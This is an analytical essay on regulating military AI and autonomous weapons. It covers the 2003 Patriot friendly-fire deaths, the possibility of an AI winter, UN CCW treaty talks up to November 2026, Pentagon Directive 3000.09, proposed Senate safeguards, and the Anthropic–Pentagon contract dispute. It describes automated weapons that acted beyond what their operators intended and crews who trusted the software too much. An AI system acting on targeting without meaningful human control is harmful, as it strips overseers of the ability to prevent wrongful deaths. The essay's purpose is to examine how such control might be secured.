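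Commanders then tried to give people more control. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that they couldn't fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, hit a US Navy F-18 instead and killed its pilot.

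The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This might have made sense under a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Because friendly flights so greatly outnumbered enemy missiles, the two fatal errors made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, even though they amounted to only about one for every 20,000 sorties. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the 18% rate unacceptable.

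Besides automation, the board blamed unreliable equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and poor communication between air defence systems. But the deaths undermine the assumption that people stay in control when AI research stalls. The Register (2004) noted that Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, listed human override among the system's key features, but Hawley argues that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

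### What would be different this time?

An AI winter that began now would leave much more behind than the one that followed the expert systems boom. Expert systems were hard to update, and many ran on specialised computers that soon became obsolete. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost and run for years, even if nobody ever trains a better one. Drones with terminal guidance and software that recommends targets are already in service, and armies would not give them up if AI development stalled.

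Armed forces would also have years of existing inventions left to adopt. A force that is just beginning could be busy into the 2030s without any new research if it takes as long as the Pentagon did with Maven. The hardware would probably also get cheaper. If a $400 guidance computer halved in price every three years, it would cost $50 after nine. Weapons can spread without technical progress too. By 2018, five countries had bought Harpy and China had reportedly copied it, according to Scharre (2018).

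This matters for ethics because a winter could freeze the error rate of targeting software without limiting how often armies use it. If 2% of a system's targets are wrong and armies use it ten times as often, it will pick ten times as many wrong targets. Had progress continued, engineers might have halved the error rate in the meantime.

Some of these systems would decay. Enemies change their vehicles and camouflage, so vision software needs new training images, and a bankrupt supplier would stop repairing faults. According to a 2023 essay in The National Interest, the Pentagon relied on private companies for continuous innovation and was not prepared for a slowdown. But an army with its own engineers and combat footage can retrain a model with existing methods. Countries that bought foreign products they cannot modify would be worse off, and might keep using software they knew was out of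 date.

### Why failure can attract money

Military funding might continue even if private investors left. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for research proposals issued between 2007 and 2023. It identifies a recurring argument that it calls "one small problem", in which the Pentagon praises a method, admits that the method does not yet work in realistic conditions and offers money to fix that.

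A 2021 call, for example, cited the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go, but questioned whether the method would work on practical problems. Under this reasoning, a limitation becomes a reason for more research, and an agency that has already invested in a method can present further spending as the way to make that investment worthwhile.

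A goal can also outlast the methods used to pursue it. In 2010 DARPA wanted a "smart camera" for ground robots that could recognise actions, such as a person leaving a building, and alert soldiers to anything unusual. In 2022 it asked for software with similar aims, but with a human analyst helping it to learn. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* also shows how quickly official opinion can change. In 2017 and 2018, calls described the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most modern AI, and several excluded it. From about 2020, calls increasingly presented its military use as inevitable, though they still acknowledged serious weaknesses.

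The study is weaker evidence about what would happen in a real winter. Funding calls show what officials hoped to get, which may differ from what they paid for, and most of these calls date from years when AI was booming. In the late 1980s, DARPA cut AI budgets because of disappointing results. But another Pentagon office, which ran President Reagan's missile defence program, contributed $15.2 million in 1987, which helped to save several parallel computing projects. Interest in robot vehicles also revived after the 1991 Gulf War.

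### Would regulators use the time?

An AI winter would give governments more time to prepare for new kinds of weapons. They might also find it easier to accept limits if they no longer expected AI to win wars for them. But they would have less reason to hurry, and the Patriot case suggests that institutions can waste a long pause.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper about the dangers of automating air defence and urged Army officials to be cautious. Little happened for the next 11 years. After the 2003 deaths, a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. This account comes from Hawley, who has an obvious interest in having been right, but the official inquiries identified many of the same problems.

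The deaths brought a much faster response. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. By July an Army briefing had recommended that crews operate the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not made their training much longer.

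Outside pressure can also fade. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group, had warned that the Strategic Computing Initiative would lead to autonomous weapons. By the time the budget cuts reached the program, the group had lost prominence and turned to other issues. Pressure might not fade in a new winter, because weapons already in use would still be killing people. Regulators would then have a motive to act, but they would be trying to restrict weapons that armies already had.

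### How likely is a winter now?

A winter could begin with a financial crash. The National Interest's essay warned that the AI bubble might burst before companies had overcome the technology's limitations. The Bank of England has also warned about the growing debt that finances AI. Some of the financing is circular. A chip maker may invest in a company that uses the money to buy its chips, so trouble at one can quickly spread to the other.

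AI could keep improving even if share prices fell. The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but people kept connecting to the internet. The technical evidence strongly suggests that AI progress is not levelling off. AI systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2024 and gold-medal standard in 2025. By 2026 researchers testing unreleased models were finding mathematical weaknesses in encryption already in use. METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI could reliably complete doubled within three weeks in the spring of 2026.

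AI's progress in mathematics and software may not carry over fully to war. AI is easier to train on proofs and code because people or programs can check the results. It is harder to check whether the men beside a truck are soldiers. Military uses that depend on recognising people and objects in confusing conditions could therefore stall while AI advances elsewhere.

A financial crash could also slow technical progress, because training the largest models requires expensive data centres. Something similar happened on a small scale in the 1980s. DARPA hoped to spend $40 million on its parallel computing program in 1986, but the program received $24 million, although its early machines were promising. A complete withdrawal of funding is less likely now because AI companies have far more paying customers than the makers of expert systems did, but many of these companies' plans still depend on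 borrowed money.

A long technical winter in the next few years therefore looks unlikely. A military winter looks even less likely while Russia and Ukraine are competing to improve their drones and the Pentagon is seeking much more money for autonomous warfare. If private investment did collapse, armed forces might be able to hire engineers and buy chips more cheaply. Military use of AI could then grow faster than it did before the collapse.

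## How fast have the rules moved?

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting a document that may or may not be legally binding. American policy has moved faster, but its latest changes mostly make it easier to field AI. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or with software that recommends targets.

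### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty adopted in 1980 that now has 128 parties. Most of its rules about weapons are in its five protocols, which cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Campaigners want a sixth protocol for autonomous weapons.

Talks on lethal autonomous weapons began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties created a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 the parties asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could therefore draft parts of an agreement, but the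 parties told it not to prejudge whether the result would be legally binding.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it as the talks went on. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states agreed. The convention's 2025 annual meeting did little to speed up the talks. It lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

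On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The report includes a working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which in den Bosch explained shortly before the adoption, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the session. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that carries a list of target types and itself selects which objects to attack, but not one that attacks only a particular formation that officers have identified. The drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia would qualify if the Ukrainian investigators are right about how it worked.

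The report also affirms that using these weapons lawfully requires control and human judgement. But many governments had wanted more. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records their complaints. Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted that the report no longer called for weapons to be reliable and predictable, or for their use to be traceable. Norway also regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian negotiators removed several safeguards.

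### How a few states prevented treaty negotiations

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do next. The CCW works by consensus, so one objector can block a decision. Russia stalled the first day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers include campaign groups, and Russia had complained in September that some of them used meetings to make political accusations against states.

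Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
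| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold's account comes from a supporter of a treaty, and much of the bargaining was private, but Jurist describes a similar outcome. The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A protocol would need consensus among the parties, so Russia or the United States could block it again.

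When a decision requires consensus, the governments that mind failure least have the most power. The expert group had completed its mandate, and without a new one, treaty supporters would have lost their only forum that includes the major military powers. So they had a reason to accept each weaker draft, while Russia could wait for the next one.

The word "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The CCW group's task is less specific because it is writing an "instrument", which may or may not be a treaty.

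Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the compromise as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

### What did the governments want?

The September transcript shows what governments asked for before the final bargaining:

| Government | Next step it wanted |
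|---|---|
| Russia | More discussion, with no new restrictions, and each state free to choose its own methods of control |
| United States | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone, reached by consensus |
| India | Further deliberation, without stigmatising new technology |
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland and others | Immediate negotiations on a binding protocol |

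The United States was more flexible than Russia. Its delegate spoke of developing an instrument and proposed specialist subgroups to work on the legal and technical details. By November, according to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

China's statement was only a few sentences long and did not mention a treaty. In a 2022 working paper, China had distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, and described the unacceptable kind as including weapons that nobody could stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would restrict them little.

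Ukraine did not speak in the September debate on autonomous weapons, although it is one of the countries testing them in combat. Its defence ministry requires a person to verify targets, but this is a national policy that Ukraine can change without other countries' agreement.

Supporters of a treaty disagreed on its form. Switzerland and Norway were willing to combine binding rules with guidelines, while France preferred a negotiating mandate but offered to work towards whatever could win consensus. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. That count includes countries outside the CCW. At the conference itself, the group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

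### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that the law of armed conflict already applies fully to weapons that use AI. An officer who sends a drone into a busy street knowing that it cannot tell a bus from an army truck already breaks the law, and a new treaty would not change that. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, a benefit that a hasty ban might prevent.

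Singapore argued that a treaty would do little if the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out of it. It might make things worse if states that joined gave up useful defensive weapons while their enemies did not. Definitions can also go out of date, so a rule written for today's drones could miss a more dangerous later weapon or forbid a safer one.

The ICRC's first argument for new law is that general principles do not give enough practical instruction. Existing law requires that a weapon can be directed at a military target, but does not specify how long a drone may search, how large an area it may cover, or whether it may look for people. At the September meeting, the ICRC said the expert group's report had restated general principles without turning them into the guidance that developers and users need. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target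 people and those with unpredictable effects.

Austria added that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Turkey's position is good evidence of this, although Turkey opposes a binding instrument. Before accepting the expert group's report, the Turkish delegate insisted that even provisions using "must" applied to each state only as far as its existing obligations went. Neither Turkey nor the United States has joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which explicitly requires states to review the legality of new weapons, so the existing law is not quite the same for every army.

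If existing law were enough, states should be able to write it down easily. Yet Brazil complained that the expert group's report had failed to recognise an existing obligation, the prohibition of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Opponents of doing so could fairly reply that even a careful restatement may accidentally create new duties. That risk is a reason to negotiate the wording of individual sentences.

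Supporters of new law have the stronger argument about what the rules should contain. Existing law provides grounds to condemn a reckless attack after it happens, but too little guidance on how to design and use a weapon that searches for targets by itself. Sceptics have the stronger argument about enforcement, because a treaty does not bind a government that refuses to join.

### What does the Pentagon require?

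The United States had a national policy before the Geneva talks began, because the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. In 2018 the US government explained to the CCW that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" meant human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not necessarily manual control of it.

The directive requires realistic testing, operator training, and controls that operators can understand. Senior officials must also approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions.

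The directive does not require anyone to approve each target, watch the attack or keep a radio link open. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search four square kilometres of open country for rocket launchers and sets it to stop searching after 20 minutes. The officer could satisfy the requirement for judgement before launch, by checking that civilians are unlikely to be there and that the drone has performed well in similar conditions. The directive does not require anyone to be able to call off the attack if a school bus arrives ten minutes later.

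The January 2023 revision kept the central phrase and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, along with a working group to help officials with the reviews. The deputy defense secretary can still waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. The policy covers weapons, so it does not apply when Maven only recommends targets. It also excludes cyber operations.

A defence secretary can change the directive without a vote in Congress. President Trump's June 2026 order set a 3 September deadline for a new version, and in July Just Security was still describing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. A law would be harder to change, which is one reason some members of Congress want to write the rules themselves.

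### Congress tries to define human judgement

On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's requirement for appropriate human judgement has lacked a clear definition. The committee tried to supply one. Under its text:

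- human operators must be able to supervise a system, and there must be a way to intervene or end its operation
- a fail-safe mechanism must allow manual control
- the system must record the data and logic it used to select targets
- testers must check that it works in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts
- the Pentagon must keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

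These provisions would go further than the directive, although much would depend on how officials interpreted them. Officials might decide that a drone flying in radio silence doesn't meet the requirement for supervision, or that a timer that ends the mission is a sufficient way to stop it. The records would help investigators after an attack like the one on the school in Minab, and would provide something like the traceability that Brazil and Norway found lacking in the Geneva text.

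The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. Republicans accepted the provisions, which largely followed a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out another senator's proposal to ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

The testing requirement may prove hard to meet because it would fall to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which the administration proposed cutting by two-thirds in its 2027 budget request. As of 3 December, Congress was still weighing changes to the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The committee's provisions were therefore still proposals.

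### Do any international rules reach software that advises?

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single country can block its resolutions, but they do not bind states. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to informal talks in New York in May 2025. A separate resolution in December 2024 covered military AI more generally, which is broad enough to include decision support systems.

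Governments have also taken this broader view at a series of international summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States presented a political declaration that expressly covers decision support. Under the declaration, governments should train the people who use military AI to guard against automation bias. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. At the Spanish summit, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not.

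The international texts that cover systems like Maven are therefore voluntary, while the one that might become binding covers only weapons. Even a strong CCW protocol might not cover the most mature military use of AI, because a person formally makes the final decision.

### Can a company set the rules?

In 2025 Anthropic won one of the Pentagon's contracts for language models. The company did not allow customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 it gave Anthropic a deadline to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight.

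On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. The war with Iran began the next day. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

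OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said it had similar limits, but the clause it published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may forbid very little. The Pentagon can weaken the clause further by changing its policy.

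The Pentagon could argue that a company should not overrule an elected government, and that a commander needs to know a supplier will not object in the middle of a war. Anthropic could answer that a company knows its product's faults and should not have to sell it for a use it considers unsafe.

The dispute showed that a company can refuse to take part, though refusing may harm it considerably, but cannot set the rules for an army that has other suppliers. Google's withdrawal from Maven had already suggested this. A company whose model was far better than any rival's would have more bargaining power, but the government would also have more reason to force it to cooperate. Anthropic may have had more influence on Congress. By early summer several Democratic senators had introduced bills on military AI, though they had other reasons to do so, including the war.

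### Rules and weapons side by side

| Date | Rules | Weapons and software |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | States adopt the CCW | The US Navy installs Phalanx, which can fire automatically |
| Early 1990s | | Israel has the Harpy drone |
| 2012 | First version of Directive 3000.09 | |
| 2014 | First CCW expert meeting on autonomous weapons | |
| 2017 | The CCW's formal expert group meets for the first time | Project Maven begins |
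| 2023 | Revised directive, first summit and first General Assembly resolution | Israel uses AI targeting systems in Gaza |
| February–April 2026 | Pentagon–Anthropic dispute | US forces use Maven in the war with Iran |
| June 2026 | Trump orders faster adoption, and a Senate committee proposes safeguards | |
| July 2026 | | A Russian drone, probably autonomous, kills three civilians |
| September 2026 | CCW experts agree on elements of an instrument | Maven has more than 100,000 users |
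| November 2026 | The CCW agrees to "elaborate" an instrument | |
| October 2027 | | The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work |
| End of 2028 | The CCW group's two-year mandate ends | |

Writing rules does not always take this long. A government can move quickly when it is writing rules for its own officials, but the CCW needs the consent of countries that want opposite things.

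Even if the CCW group finishes on time and the parties agree to a binding protocol at the end of 2028, the protocol could not take effect before mid-2029. Under the convention, a new protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. By then, the first 10 years of the 10 to 15 that Morgan and colleagues considered in 2018 would have passed.

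## Which safeguards make sense when the trajectory is unknown?

A CCW protocol that took effect in 2029 might arrive early or far too late, depending on how soon armed forces come to rely on autonomous weapons. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this general problem in 1980, and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify intervening. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

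Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could cheaply reverse. He thought mistakes were hardest to correct when a technology had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Small drones have few of these features, so an army could reprogram or scrap them at little expense. But Collingridge noticed that competition between countries narrows their choices, because rivals try to build better versions of the same thing and stop looking for alternatives. An army that gave up autonomous drones would worry more about facing an enemy that still had them than about the money it had lost.

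The most pessimistic version of the dilemma is wrong, since industrial democracies have greatly reduced pollution and made flying very safe, as the law professor Edward Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Regulators did best when they already understood how the harm occurred, even if the technology was new. This is encouraging for some military AI, because the 2003 Patriot deaths showed how people can be killed when hurried crews trust a machine too much. Parson is less hopeful about technologies with vague boundaries, among which he includes AI. A rule that covers everything called "AI" may restrict harmless software, and developers of a dangerous weapon may easily evade it.

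### Will a rule arrive in time?

Entrenchment is the point at which forces depend on a practice so heavily that a rule against it becomes very costly. If governments need *R* years to agree on a rule and apply it, and entrenchment is *E* years away, the rule arrives in time only if

*R* < *E*

As an illustration, suppose a careful treaty takes 10 years and a simpler, rougher rule takes three. Suppose also that entrenchment takes four years on the rapid path, 12 on the steady path and 30 in an AI winter.

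| Path | Years until entrenchment | Careful treaty (10 years) | Rough rule (3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid take-off | 4 | 6 years late | 1 year early |
| Steady progress | 12 | 2 years early | 9 years early |
| AI winter | 30 | 20 years early | 27 years early |

On the rapid path, the careful treaty will be late even if governments start now, because negotiations needed to begin six years ago, so only a quicker rule can help. On the steady path, governments that start now have only two years to spare, so the treaty will also be late if they first spend three years finding out which path they are on.

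### When is a badly fitting rule worth having?

A rule that takes officials three years to write may forbid a useful defensive weapon or overlook a dangerous one. Its reasoning may also go out of date. An article in Just Security notes that the Red Cross supported a ban on blinding lasers partly because their victims could never recover, a claim that advances in medicine may undermine.

Let *C* be the cost of the bad fit, *L* the extra harm if the rule comes too late, and *p* the probability of a rapid take-off. If the careful treaty would be in time on the other two paths, the rough rule is worth having when

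*p* × *L* > *C*

If acting too late would cause 100 units of harm and a bad fit would cause 5, the rough rule is worthwhile whenever the chance of a rapid take-off exceeds 5%. At a 10% chance, waiting would cause 10 units of harm on average, twice as much as acting early, so even someone who thinks a rapid take-off is unlikely should want the rough rule. But if a bad fit would cause 20 units, the same person should wait for the treaty.

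Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh its drawbacks. The harm from a bad rule is also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. In war, a bad rule may increase civilian deaths if soldiers use artillery in place of a banned weapon that would have killed fewer people.

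Early rules therefore make sense if they would do little damage if wrong. Parson recommends controls that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn more. It would be safer to keep a rule in force and require its parties to review its definitions every five years than to let it expire after five years unless governments renewed it. In a forum that works by consensus, a single opponent could end an expiring rule by refusing to renew it.

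### What if rivals do not comply?

The formula assumes that an early rule prevents all the harm of a late one. If some countries ignore it, it may prevent only a share *s* of the harm, and the condition becomes

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

With a 10% chance of take-off and the original values of 100 for the harm and 5 for the burden of the rule, the rule is worthwhile only if it prevents more than half of the harm. Cheating may also increase the burden, because the countries that comply could lose battles. Morgan and colleagues took this risk as seriously as the ethical concerns, asking in their preface whether self-restraint would put the United States at a disadvantage.

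Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) quotes experts who met in 1991 to discuss blinding lasers and concluded that rich countries would have these weapons to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years. Their armies might therefore be better off if nobody had them. Cheap drones spread much faster, which makes this argument stronger for a country that is ahead, but it is unlikely to persuade a country that is currently losing a war.

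The model also treats entrenchment as a single date, although an army can lose human judgement gradually, and different weapons become entrenched at different times. Terminal guidance may already be entrenched in Ukraine. The two periods are also not independent. A shocking attack might speed up negotiations, but the prospect of a ban might make an army hurry to field a weapon first.

Finally, a late rule is still possible and can be useful, although the delay makes it more expensive and leaves more victims. The Ottawa Treaty, for example, banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after armies had used them for decades.

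### The ban on blinding lasers

The best example of a rule that came in time is the 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) on lasers designed to blind people permanently. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that several countries, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States, were then researching such weapons. The Red Cross expected them to cost no more than an ordinary rifle.

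Sweden proposed banning the use of lasers against people in 1988, without success, according to a US legal memorandum published by the ICRC. The ICRC then held expert meetings from 1989 to 1991 and campaigned with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. At the CCW's first review conference in October 1995, countries that were expected to resist a ban stayed silent, according to a memo from Stop Killer Robots (2014). *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* (Carnahan, 1996) records that all 44 participating states accepted the protocol on blinding laser weapons by consensus.

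The protocol banning blinding lasers took effect in July 1998. The Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) reproduces the ICRC's statement that this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that a weapon had been outlawed before it reached the battlefield.

The process took about nine years from the first expert meeting, and governments had begun discussing laser weapons more than 20 years before they adopted the protocol. The rule still came in time because the weapons were only on the verge of large-scale production. The same conference was supposed to strengthen the rules on landmines, which armies had long relied on, but it did not finish that task, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. This contrast fits the timing test, though armies also found mines more useful than blinding lasers.

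The protocol let states ban blinding lasers without first agreeing on whether existing law already prohibited them. India and Sweden thought it did. Carnahan, who had reviewed weapons for the US Air Force, thought the lasers were lawful, because the law forbids only suffering that is unnecessary for a weapon's military purpose. Governments in Geneva could also ban autonomous weapons without first settling whether they are already illegal.

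The law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that no party had violated the protocol and no state had used such a laser in war. This may slightly overstate compliance. Ratnasabapathy describes an American soldier who lost the sight of one eye in 1991 after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. The ICRC considered the soldier an early victim. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Military Using* reports a US official's concern that Chinese laser weapons appeared to violate the protocol. But the protocol forbids using and transferring these weapons, not owning them, so their existence would not prove a breach.

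### Could a ban on autonomous weapons work the same way?

Crootof drew on her own research and a study by Sean Watts to list 12 conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. She thought only one, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The table applies seven of the conditions to the situation in late 2026.

| Condition | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
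|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Useful, but not decisive | No, especially where jamming is heavy |
| Another way to do the job | Yes, lasers that dazzle temporarily | Piloted drones, if the radio link survives |
| Not yet in service | Largely true | No longer true of some types |
| Clear and narrow scope | Yes, lasers designed to blind permanently | Disputed |
| Causes unnecessary suffering | Widely accepted | Not by nature, since the explosives are ordinary |
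| Public concern | Strong | Strong |
| Detectable violations | Partly, from eye injuries | Rarely |

Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons are both cheap enough to spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and both use technology with many legitimate purposes. The United States accepted the ban on blinding lasers on condition that it did not restrict lasers for aiming weapons or measuring distances. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly exempt navigation software and self-driving cars.

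Human Rights Watch recognised that autonomous weapons could change war far more than blinding lasers would have, and argued that this made a ban more urgent. That is a good argument for a ban, but it doesn't make one easier to get, because armies will be less willing to give up a weapon the more it could change war.

Narrow wording made the laser protocol acceptable, but it can also create loopholes. In 1899 several powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 German troops released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which were not projectiles. A ban on drones that choose targets "without human involvement" would leave a similar loophole, since an army could comply by having an officer press a button at launch.

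Crootof concluded that states might agree to regulate weapons they would not prohibit, and proposed a general convention with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) makes a similar argument based on the CCW's 1996 landmine rules, which restricted mines without banning them completely.

### How would anyone detect a violation?

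Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what a drone's software is allowed to do. An update can make a drone autonomous overnight, so a witness on the ground could not tell whether a pilot had approved an attack.

Investigators can learn something from details of wreckage, such as the missing antennas and unencrypted code in Zaporizhzhia. But an army that wanted to hide a violation could fit an antenna and encrypt the code.

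Inspecting the software before a war would be more reliable, but no army would show its code to a likely enemy, who could use it to work out how to fool the weapon. One partial solution is a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the software. Changing even one line of code produces a different fingerprint. Each army could deposit fingerprints of its approved software with a neutral body and keep the code secret. After a suspicious attack, the body could check whether software recovered from a drone matched. This would expose an unapproved program only if the drone's memory survived, and it would not show whether the approved software was legal.

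### Measures that are useful on every path

*Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* (Anderson, 2016) describes proposals ranging from a complete pre-emptive ban to the ordinary legal review of new weapons. Governments can adopt more than one, because different measures have different deadlines.

Legal review, realistic testing, records of decisions and incident hotlines would be useful even in an AI winter, because armed forces already have systems that need them. Sarma and colleagues recommend prioritizing such investments, which do not depend on a forecast.

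An army could require legal review and testing for every system that meets two criteria from Simmons-Edler and colleagues. The system must need machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks such as misidentifying targets, and it must contribute to decisions about using force, even if it only gives advice. These criteria would cover Maven but exclude older automatic weapons such as Phalanx, which have their own rules and tests. The army would repeat the review whenever an update added new types of target or made the software less accurate.

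A computer can do the first check of an update in hours. Speed matters because Ukrainian developers update battlefield software within days, and commanders would object that soldiers may die while lawyers deliberate. Suppose the testers keep 5,000 images that the developers have never seen. Software with a 2% error rate should get about 100 of them wrong. If an updated version gets 130 wrong, the difference is probably not due to chance, and a full review should begin. An update that passes and adds no new targets could go into service the same day.

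The images must come from varied places, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly adjusting a system for one region can make it perform worse elsewhere. Testers must also replace the images regularly, or developers will start designing software for the test.

Engineers from the companies that make the software could help with weapons reviews. Participants in a 2019 workshop recommended including the private sector in the review committees, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). These engineers know their products' faults but have a financial interest in approval, so they should give evidence but not vote.

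Records of what an officer knew and how long he or she had to decide would help investigators tell a software error from a careless decision. Hotlines would let one army tell another that a stray drone had malfunctioned. But a phone call cannot stop an automated exchange that lasts three minutes. Armies should therefore also program their weapons to stop attacking after the first exchange of fire unless an officer orders them to continue. An enemy could take advantage of the pause, so defences against incoming missiles and drones should be exempt.

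### Measures that wait for a warning sign

Other restrictions are too burdensome to impose unless development speeds up. Allied governments could agree now on an emergency rule barring any new type of autonomous weapon from service until it passes a common set of tests, even when the military need is urgent. The rule would take effect 30 days after an agreed warning sign appears.

Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that automates more than half of AI research or completes several-week software projects by itself. A more direct military sign would be one army carrying out more than a tenth of its drone attacks without a human approving the target.

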